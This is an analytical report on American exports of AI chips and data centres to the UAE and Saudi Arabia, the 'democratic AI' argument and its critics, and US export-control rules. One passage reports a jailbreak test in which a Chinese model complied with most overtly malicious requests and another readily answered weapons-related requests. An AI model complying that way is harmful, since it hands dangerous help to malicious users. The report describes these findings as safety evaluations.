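# Exporting AI computing power to authoritarian states as a "democratic alternative": the arguments and the critiques

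## What is being exported, and to which governments?

Since May 2025, the United States government and American technology companies have been arranging to supply the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia with hardware for advanced artificial intelligence. The most important component is the AI chip, a specialised processor that developers install by the tens of thousands in data centres to train AI models and then run them for users. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. The US government uses export controls to limit where the best chips can go. These rules allow a government to forbid shipments of sensitive goods or attach conditions to them. A seller must obtain a licence for each export to a restricted country.

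Both buyers are monarchies whose people do not choose their rulers. American companies and officials have nonetheless defended the deals as a way to spread "democratic AI" before China spreads its own AI. Critics reply that the chips will strengthen autocrats or leak to China, and that the word "democratic" is used to make a commercial and strategic bargain look better. Either side could be right about one deal and wrong about another, because "export" covers several arrangements that leave the host government with quite different powers.

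### Four kinds of export

The simplest arrangement is a sale, in which a foreign company buys chips and runs them in its own building. The company decides who uses them and for what. The chips keep working even if relations with Washington sour, although the supplier can withhold spare parts and software support. The American government has leverage over the buyer through the terms of the licence and the buyer's wish for another shipment. The largest sales to Gulf firms approved so far took this form. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

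An American company can also build data centres abroad and keep ownership of the chips. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, does this in the UAE and Bahrain. It chooses the staff and the customers, and the host government can use the machines only if it becomes a customer. But the data centres are on the host's territory, so the host grants the permits, its grid carries the electricity, its courts have jurisdiction over local employees, and it could send in police if relations broke down.

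Customers can rent computing power over a network without any chips being shipped to them. If a ministry in Riyadh rents chips in Virginia, the provider can close its account the same day. A Chinese firm that is barred from importing the best chips might also rent them in a country that can import them. American export licences for the UAE therefore limited Chinese remote use. Those limits ended in July 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped requiring the licences, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an American journal of law and security policy.

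Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, may also be exported. A developer that wants its model to respond quickly to users in the Gulf has reason to keep a copy of the weights on servers there. Storage gives the host government no right to the file, but a file is easier to steal than a chip. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer's consent, and the developer may never find out. The Just Security analysts expect such theft to become harder to prevent in the UAE, because the American government now has less visibility and legal authority there.

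Actual projects mix these forms. In October 2026 Humain, a Saudi state company, announced 84 megawatts of new capacity, of which 50 will serve an American customer it has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Categories can also shift. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors, which would move its purchases, at least formally, from the first kind of export towards the second.

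### The companies and their projects

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, G42's Saudi counterpart. A sale to either "foreign owner" is therefore close to a sale to the state.

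G42 leads the biggest project, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The US and UAE governments unveiled it during President Trump's visit in May 2025, under the new US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. Its partners are the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

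Stargate UAE is named after Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building data centres in the United States. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI's May 2025 announcement, paired the Abu Dhabi cluster with Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI described the deal as the first under OpenAI for Countries, its programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure, and said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Reuters reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology.

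Saudi plans are more scattered. Humain intends to build more than 6 gigawatts across the kingdom and maintains that the work is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* in the Riyadh business paper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). The best-known part of these plans is a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced with Humain in November 2025. A year later, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) still described it as a future project.

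### From megawatts to chips

The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power, more than floor space, limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. According to the Just Security analysts, 35,000 Blackwell chips are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to roughly 2.9 kilowatts per chip. That is more than the chip itself draws because it includes a share of the power for cooling, networking and the ordinary processors around it.

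Humain's October 2026 programme provides a check on this rate, with around 27,000 chips in up to 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. The two rates differ by about 9 per cent, which is close enough for round figures from separate sources. At these rates, 1 gigawatt could power between 320,000 and 350,000 Blackwell chips, and 5 gigawatts between 1.6 and 1.75 million. These rates apply to one generation of hardware, and later chips may need more or less power, so the estimates for sites that open years from now are only a rough guide to size.

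| Project | Planned size | Blackwell chips it could hold | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 1.6–1.75 million | First two buildings complete; layout of later phases under review |
| Stargate UAE, inside the campus | 1 GW | 320,000–350,000 | First 200 MW built and in commissioning |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | 480,000–525,000 | Work begun on the first 100 MW |
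| xAI and Humain | 500 MW | 160,000–175,000 | Announcement only |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW | 32,000–35,000 | Out to tender, with an option to double |
| Humain and Nvidia programme | 84 MW | about 27,000 (the companies' own figure) | First phase due to start in late 2026 |

The Saudi rows may overlap because the Nvidia chips could go into one of the other sites, so adding the rows up could overstate the total. The information on the two sites where Humain is furthest along comes from the trade publication MEED. *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) covers the Red Sea campus, and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) covers the Riyadh site, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion.

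In both countries, far less has been delivered than planned. In May 2025 OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to go live in 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that by early December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, had finished the two buildings that will house this capacity and was starting commissioning, the testing done before a site enters service. The two buildings account for a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4 per cent of the full campus's.

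Even the 5-gigawatt figure has become less firm. Four of Reuters' sources expected the later phases to become a network of sites across the country, a change that followed Iranian attacks on the Gulf. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Supplying the electricity is also a difficulty. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that at full capacity the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

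Chip deliveries are further behind plans than construction is. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier talks, and Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years, which would need 1.7 to 1.9 gigawatts, more than the whole of Stargate UAE. The licences of November 2025 allowed each company 35,000, enough to fill a tenth of Stargate UAE, or half of the two buildings now complete. The Just Security analysts found that G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size by July 2026. Humain had received at least some of its chips in December 2025. There is no public figure for how many chips are now running in either company's data centres. Claims that the Gulf is already a great AI power, whether admiring or alarmed, are therefore based on announcements.

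### How the buyers are governed

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest in oil, leads it in practice. The emirates' hereditary rulers together hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that a limited electorate votes for some members of a federal advisory body, but the state bans political parties. Foreigners make up the overwhelming majority of residents, and the law restricts the civil liberties of both citizens and noncitizens.

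Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with no elected officials at the national level. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* attributes the government's hold on power partly to pervasive surveillance, the criminalisation of dissent and oil-funded public spending. It reports some loosening between December 2024 and February 2025, when the authorities freed dozens of imprisoned activists and social media users, but arrests for peaceful speech continued. It also counts at least 356 executions in 2025, a record for the second year running.

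Freedom House, an American non-governmental organisation, publishes an annual index of political rights and civil liberties, and says the first edition covered 1972. The current edition, *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), rates 195 countries and 13 territories on their record in 2025. Assessors answer 25 questions, each worth 0 to 4 points. Ten concern political rights, such as whether voters chose the head of government and whether an opposition could win power. The other fifteen concern civil liberties, including the press, the courts, assembly and freedom of movement. The two subtotals determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

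| Country | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Total (of 100) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 | 13 | 18 | Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 8 | 9 | Not Free |
| China | −2 | 11 | 9 | Not Free |

China's negative score comes from an extra question about whether a government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a territory. Freedom House deducted three points for policies in Xinjiang, Tibet and Inner Mongolia. Without the deduction, China would score 12, above Saudi Arabia. China's figures leave out Hong Kong and Tibet, which Freedom House rates separately.

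The index measures domestic freedom. It doesn't cover a government's alliances or what it would do with a large stock of chips. Saudi Arabia and China have the same score, and the UAE scores only nine points higher, so any justification for selling to Saudi Arabia and the UAE while restricting sales to China has to rest on something other than their domestic politics.

### May 2025 to December 2026

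- May 2025: the American and Emirati presidents unveil the Abu Dhabi campus. A week later OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate UAE.
- November 2025: Musk and Humain announce their 500-megawatt data centre, and the Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain.
- December 2025: Humain receives its first Blackwell chips.
- March 2026: Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain.
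- July 2026: the Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on chip exports to the UAE. Saudi Arabia does not get the same treatment.
- September 2026: construction starts at Oxagon, and Reuters reports the rethink of the Abu Dhabi campus.
- October 2026: Humain and Nvidia announce the 84-megawatt programme. The cloud company Nebius signs up as first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the Saudi development zone on the Red Sea, in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).
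- November 2026: Jensen Huang, who had championed the Gulf deals as Nvidia's chief executive, falls from his post. Analysts who spoke to Hancock expect the company to honour its contracts there.
- December 2026: Khazna completes the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi and prepares to hand over a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman, as reported by Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

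## What does "a democratic alternative" mean, and who argues for it?

When American companies call their Gulf exports democratic, the word has to describe the product, the company that makes it, or the group of countries the sale is supposed to strengthen, since it can hardly describe the buyers. OpenAI has used it in all three ways. The US government, which decides whether the chips can be exported, mostly defends the exports in other terms.

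### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, about two weeks before it announced Stargate UAE. It offered governments help with building data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a jointly financed fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", meaning AI whose development and use protect "long-standing democratic principles". It gave as examples that people should be free to choose how they work with AI and direct it, that governments should not use AI "to amass control", and that a free market should ensure competition.

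Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, put the case more starkly in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, saying the world was "going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic" AI. Axios traced the idea to a 2024 newspaper article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Lehane had also tied it to the United States before the launch. He talked of making it easy for countries to build on American, democratic rails, the regulatory news service MLex reported.

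OpenAI later added a note on security, principles for the programme (September 2025) and a policy on adapting ChatGPT to particular countries. In the security note, OpenAI promises that no one will get access to its models without its approval, and that it will assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. OpenAI also accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous for some locations. These measures protect the models from theft and misuse, but the note sets no limit on what a host government may do with a model once it is running.

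OpenAI sets out those limits in its policy on adaptation, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance in any country. A national version of ChatGPT may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. The policy accepts some censorship required by local law, but ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

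### The US government's case

The Trump administration talks mainly about American technology and its share of the world market. The Tony Blair Institute's *The US AI Opportunity* lists the three pillars of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as innovation, infrastructure and a global AI agenda. The plan's first line describes "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, cloud services, models and applications, sold together.

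Other officials have made a diplomatic case. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called American technical achievements "powerful instruments of diplomacy abroad" in a speech quoted in *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world* (Goldman, 2025). The Commerce Department requires the buyers, G42 and Humain, to meet security and reporting conditions on how they look after the chips. Phenomenal World (2026) is more critical, describing the administration's Gulf policy as transactional and aimed at self-enrichment and the dominance of American firms.

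OpenAI and the government support the same shipments, but they could disagree about what should run on the chips. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. By that standard, a Saudi data centre running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips would still be a partial success. It would be a defeat for OpenAI, whose product is meant to displace Chinese models. The government's case is also less open to the charge of hypocrisy, because the government doesn't promise that the exports will make anyone in the Gulf freer.

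### Four meanings of "democratic"

The speakers rely on four different claims, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

| Meaning | Claim | What would show it in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A company in a democracy made the product | The home country of the chip and model developers |
| User protection | Rules protect the people who use it | ChatGPT's answers to Emirati users on sensitive subjects, with notices of anything removed |
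| State restraint | Governments cannot use it to tighten their control | Enforceable limits on ministries and security agencies |
| Alliance | Its spread strengthens a bloc led by democracies | Emirati decisions that favour the bloc over China |

Stargate UAE easily meets the test of origin. It also arguably serves an alliance, since the UAE reportedly agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Nobody can judge user protection and state restraint until the data centre is running. OpenAI's example of free competition fits none of the four tests well. Markets can be competitive under many kinds of government, and in Abu Dhabi the president's brother controls the company leading the project.

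OpenAI's announcement begins with the aims of protecting users and restraining the state. Within a paragraph, OpenAI adds that working closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI. That would follow from those aims if Washington pressed its partners to respect their citizens' rights, but the announcement contains no evidence that Washington does. In it, OpenAI asks partner countries only for investment and doesn't mention political reform.

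A month later, the meaning shifted again. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) starts with AI "shaped by democratic principles", then stresses the importance of ensuring that AI around the world is "based on American rather than PRC technology" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). Here a product counts as democratic because of where it comes from. OpenAI's comments to the government on the AI Action Plan follow the same pattern. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, and OpenAI contrasted American-led AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

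By August 2025, OpenAI was describing the programme as one for "our allies and partners" (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025). That wording can include a monarchy such as the UAE, which the word "democracies" would exclude. OpenAI comes close to admitting the difficulty in an undated statement on national security and law enforcement work, where it writes that some American allies or partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says strategic alignment may matter in those cases but "should not decide the question by itself", and promises also to weigh human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. If OpenAI applied that standard to data-centre deals, it would have to show more than the UAE's usefulness against China.

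More recently, OpenAI has favoured the word "democratization". The policy agenda it published in June (OpenAI 2026) lists this first among its principles and defines it as resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". OpenAI's *Our principles* describes the few as a handful of companies that control superintelligence, and its remedy is to give AI to as many people as possible. Offering ChatGPT to every resident of the UAE would count as progress on this measure, even if the state also gained more control over those residents.

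### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for exporting as a democratic alternative runs as follows.

1. The buyer will get AI from someone.
2. If the United States refuses, the supplier will be China.
3. The American product carries better safeguards than the Chinese one.
4. The remaining risks, such as theft, diversion to China and misuse by the host government, can be contained.

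The conclusion is that supplying the buyer does more for democracy than refusing.

**The buyer will get AI from someone.** This is easier to show for models than for computing power. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reports that governments across the Middle East and Asia were already running open models on their own machines, because data rules stopped them from using services that OpenAI and Anthropic ran from abroad. They could download those models freely, which is impossible with chips. A defender of the Gulf deals would need to show that the buyers could have obtained a comparable amount of computing power elsewhere, and how soon. If refused, the buyers might instead rent chips in another country or build more slowly.

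**The argument assumes that the other supplier will be China.** Lehane makes this assumption when he offers the world two options. The open models in Computer Weekly's account included the Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but also Llama, from the American company Meta. A government can therefore reject OpenAI without choosing a Chinese model. For chips, the assumption needs evidence of backfill, meaning that Chinese companies have enough good chips to spare and Gulf buyers are willing to take them.

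**The American product carries better safeguards.** Some evidence supports this, though it concerns a different danger. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, collects it in *2028* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, a newer Chinese model, was far less likely than leading American models to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

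These tests measure how models respond when a user asks for something dangerous. A model could do well on them and still help a ministry sort citizens' messages by political opinion. Relevant evidence would compare how American and Chinese systems answer questions in Arabic about Emirati politics, and what each supplier does when its customer is a security agency.

The premise is also weaker for sales of chips than for access to OpenAI's models. If G42 buys Nvidia chips and runs them in its own building, it can load a Chinese model or one of its own, and OpenAI's rules, which cover only OpenAI's models, won't apply. Any safeguards on that sale have to come from the export licence or the contract.

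OpenAI's security note describes the controls the company intends to use. Showing that they can contain the risks would require inspection results, records of attempted thefts, and examples of requests that the company or the government refused. It would also require some reason to believe that the US government or OpenAI would act on a serious breach, even if that could mean shutting down a project worth tens of billions of dollars.

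### Objections to the label

Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow who wrote *The Tech Coup*, objected to the label soon after the UAE deal in her Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*. She found it hard to imagine how OpenAI could build "democratic rails" in a country hostile to free expression, where the US State Department itself had documented political prisoners and widespread censorship. She also doubted the promise of sovereignty, because the Cloud Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. In her view, the programme primarily serves American commercial and strategic interests, and its language of democracy and sovereignty is superficial.

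Specialists interviewed by Computer Weekly doubted the effects as well as the wording. Jan Völkel, a University of Ottawa professor who monitors political change in the Middle East and North Africa, expected the UAE to use modern technology "to control and suppress citizens" and saw no particular reason to hope for political improvement. The head of a political advisory firm, who asked not to be named, thought OpenAI would fine-tune its model to local requirements, so existing limits on speech would apply to it too. Gulf states were free to join the negotiations for the first international AI treaty, which covers democracy, human rights and the rule of law, but a Council of Europe spokesperson told the magazine that none took part.

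The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* focuses on who makes the decisions. OpenAI and the US government choose the partner countries, and the partner's government negotiates the terms. The people who will use the system have no vote at either stage. "You can't conflate governments and humans," Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the publication. She argued that giving AI to a government that does not protect free expression helps it consolidate control. The Preamble contrasts this with Taiwan, where the government convened citizen juries to help set the rules for the ride-hailing company Uber. This idea of democratic technology is more demanding than any of the exporters' four, because it requires the public to help write the rules. OpenAI's May 2025 announcement briefly mentioned future "global democratic input to shape AI", but OpenAI did not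 make it a condition of any partnership.

The best reply is that an alternative only has to be better than the rival on offer. The UAE will remain a monarchy whoever supplies its chips, and a supplier with published red lines may be preferable to one without them. Valentin Weber, a specialist on China's technology exports at the German Council on Foreign Relations, gave this view some support when he told Computer Weekly that growing American involvement "will dent adoption of Chinese technology" in the UAE. OpenAI's Jason Kwon has made a more ambitious case for engagement, but the comparison with China doesn't depend on it.

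The reply answers the complaint that OpenAI is dealing with an autocracy. But "less open to abuse than the Chinese version" is a much lower standard than OpenAI's own definition, in which governments do not use AI to amass control at all.

The argument also needs to account for quantity. If, for example, China could have supplied only a tenth of the computing power, and safeguards make each American chip half as useful for repression, the state would still end up with five times the capacity for repression that China could have given it. These numbers are invented, but they show why comparing safeguards is not enough without also comparing scale. American technology may also add to Chinese technology without replacing it. Weber expected the Chinese AI already in the UAE's public surveillance systems to stay there for some time.

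Some defenders of the deals don't use the word "democratic". The unnamed adviser said the UAE's goal was not to be a democracy but to be a place where citizens "are richer and enjoy a good life". A supporter of the exports could base the argument on better healthcare and schooling alone. That argument would be easier to test, but it would give no reason to prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one that brought the same benefits.

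### Amodei's opposing conclusion

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears authoritarian AI but draws a different conclusion about where the computing power should go. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies. As Transformer summarises it, the allies would build up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the most important chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face militarily superior democracies. This plan makes political change a condition of access, whereas OpenAI for Countries offers the infrastructure first.

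*The AGI Entente Delusion*, an essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Transformer questions Amodei and OpenAI's shared belief that China is racing the United States to the most powerful AI. It points out that China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that American laboratories are pursuing. If that reading is right, there is less reason to hurry, whether to export chips or to withhold them.

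In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranks the actors he fears most. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and would not sell it chips, chip-making tools or data centres. Democracies that are competitive in AI are second, followed by non-democratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies such as his own. He considers the countries hosting data centres less dangerous than China because they can run advanced models but cannot develop better ones. Their governments could still, in principle, seize the buildings and use the AI inside for their own ends.

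In a footnote to the essay, however, Amodei says such data centres could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and he sees little risk unless they are very large. On balance he advises caution about putting "very large datacenters" in countries with weaker institutions and rule of law. He gives no figure for "very large", but the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would presumably qualify, while a 100-megawatt site might not.

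### Gulf money and Anthropic's current position

Amodei had already made one concession over Gulf money. In July 2025 he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without it.

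In the memo, Amodei distinguished accepting Middle Eastern capital from building computing power in the region. He still opposed large training clusters there because he thought it dangerous to hand the "supply chain" of AI to authoritarian governments. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no leverage, though he conceded that the hope of further money could give them "some soft power". He considered selling Anthropic's services in the region "pure positive", so long as the company built no data centres there and enforced its rules on use.

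Amodei also expected to be called a hypocrite, and wrote in advance that a company can consistently argue that nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly do it once the policy has failed and everyone else is doing it. The logic is sound, but OpenAI, or any other company building in Abu Dhabi, could also use it by replying that its rivals would build there if it didn't. That reply is close to the first premise of the export argument. Amodei's position therefore depends on his other claim, that a data centre gives a government more power than a shareholding does. This is plausible for a small stake, because a host government might be able to seize a model and run it, which a minority shareholder cannot do.

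MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It invested again in May, in a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX and also controls G42. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that by June MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Emirati state therefore had a financial interest in American companies on both sides of the argument about Gulf data centres.

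The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) accuses Anthropic of a double standard. Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who broadly supports chip controls on China, told the outlet that MGX's investment made the company's anti-authoritarian arguments look like "a cynical policy position". The Intercept thought MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because it had invested late. Anthropic declined to comment. The investment is a reason to doubt the company's motives, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about data centres.

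Anthropic's policy now overlaps with OpenAI's more than the contrast between the two companies suggests. In *2028*, published two weeks before the second MGX investment was announced, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls for tighter controls on China, including on its use of chips in foreign data centres. It also urges the Trump administration to promote American AI hardware and models around the world, arguing, as OpenAI does in its second premise, that American infrastructure would deny Chinese companies a foothold.

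The two companies still differ on how to keep China out of foreign markets. Anthropic warns that Chinese companies could fill data centres abroad with older chips if they can use American ones at home, so it would start by cutting off China's supply of American chips. It is also more selective about where it puts its own data centres. On its policy page, Anthropic says it is exploring sites in "other democratic countries", which would rule out the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Its recommendation that the government promote American hardware abroad is not limited to democracies.

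## Which export rules decide whether the chips can be shipped?

OpenAI and Anthropic can choose where to build, but they must follow American export law to send advanced AI chips to Abu Dhabi. The US Commerce Department decides which shipments need permission and what the recipient must promise in return. It has changed the rules for the Gulf repeatedly since 2023. In the UAE, the requirements now depend mainly on who the buyer is. In Saudi Arabia, every purchase of the best chips still needs a licence.

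### How the controls work

Congress gave the executive branch its authority over these exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, uses that authority to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, along with some purely military items. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS can loosen or tighten controls quickly. For example, BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE took effect four days before the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it.

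An exporter first has to classify the item. Advanced AI chips fall under the number 3A090, and the computers and servers built around them under 4A090. BIS ranks the chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class, and 3A090.b covers some weaker chips. The Blackwell chips bound for the Gulf are far above the 4,800 threshold.

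The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered Country Groups, and a country can be in more than one. Group A:5 contains close partners, which get the most favourable treatment, and Group B covers most of the world. Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Until July 2026 the UAE was in B, D:3 and D:4.

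If exporting the item to its destination requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which normally consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments. BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions such as inspections, reports or limits on who may use the chips. It can also change how it judges applications while keeping the licence requirement, as it did for certain chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

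A licence exception lets qualifying exports go ahead without a licence application. The most generous is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which is open to buyers in Group A:5. The exporter must still confirm that the item, recipient and use all qualify, and must obtain written statements and keep records.

Finally, part 744 of the EAR controls exports for particular uses and to particular users. It can require a licence for a shipment that has passed every other test, for example when the exporter knows that the goods will support a foreign weapons programme.

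### From the 2023 licence to the 2025 approvals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with China as the target. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from close partners. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, a list drawn up to slow the spread of missiles, so shipping the chips to data centres there required American permission.

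In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This much broader scheme divided countries into three tiers.

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips almost freely.
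- China and the other arms-embargoed countries made up the bottom tier and were to get almost nothing.
- Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, was in the middle tier. BIS capped each country's general allocation at 790 million TPP through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

Approved companies could exceed the country caps. A "universal validated end user", based in the United States or a top-tier country, could build data centres around the world on a single authorisation. It had to keep most of its computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. The customs bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* made the company responsible for staying within these shares. Companies from the middle tier, such as G42, could obtain a separate "national" status. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced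 closed models.

American companies and several partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, just before Trump's visit to the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But the rule, including its worldwide licence requirement for the best chips, stayed in the EAR until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, BIS chose to enforce that requirement only for some countries and buyers. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis.

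Gulf buyers still needed licences after the Diffusion Rule was dropped, because the 2023 licence requirement remained in force. The Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain six months later, in November 2025. Just Security reports that it did so only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, and that the State Department hinted at continuing worries over sensitive technology. The approvals also came after a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's family had set up with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The sequence raises a question about motive, but does not show that the purchase influenced the licences.

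The department did not specify the security and reporting requirements it attached to the two approvals, though it said BIS would monitor compliance. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, supports the exports but urged the government to publish the requirements so that companies would know what standard to meet for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries. The fourth premise of the export argument is that the remaining risks can be contained, but outsiders, whether they defend or criticize the deals, cannot judge whether the requirements would do this without seeing them.

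### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

The retreat from the Diffusion Rule also made it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, they had needed one to sell to any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer was in Dubai or Singapore. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into its new worldwide licence system, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

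On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips had always applied to entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Non-enforcement had covered only sales that involved no such entity, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Until further notice, BIS allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

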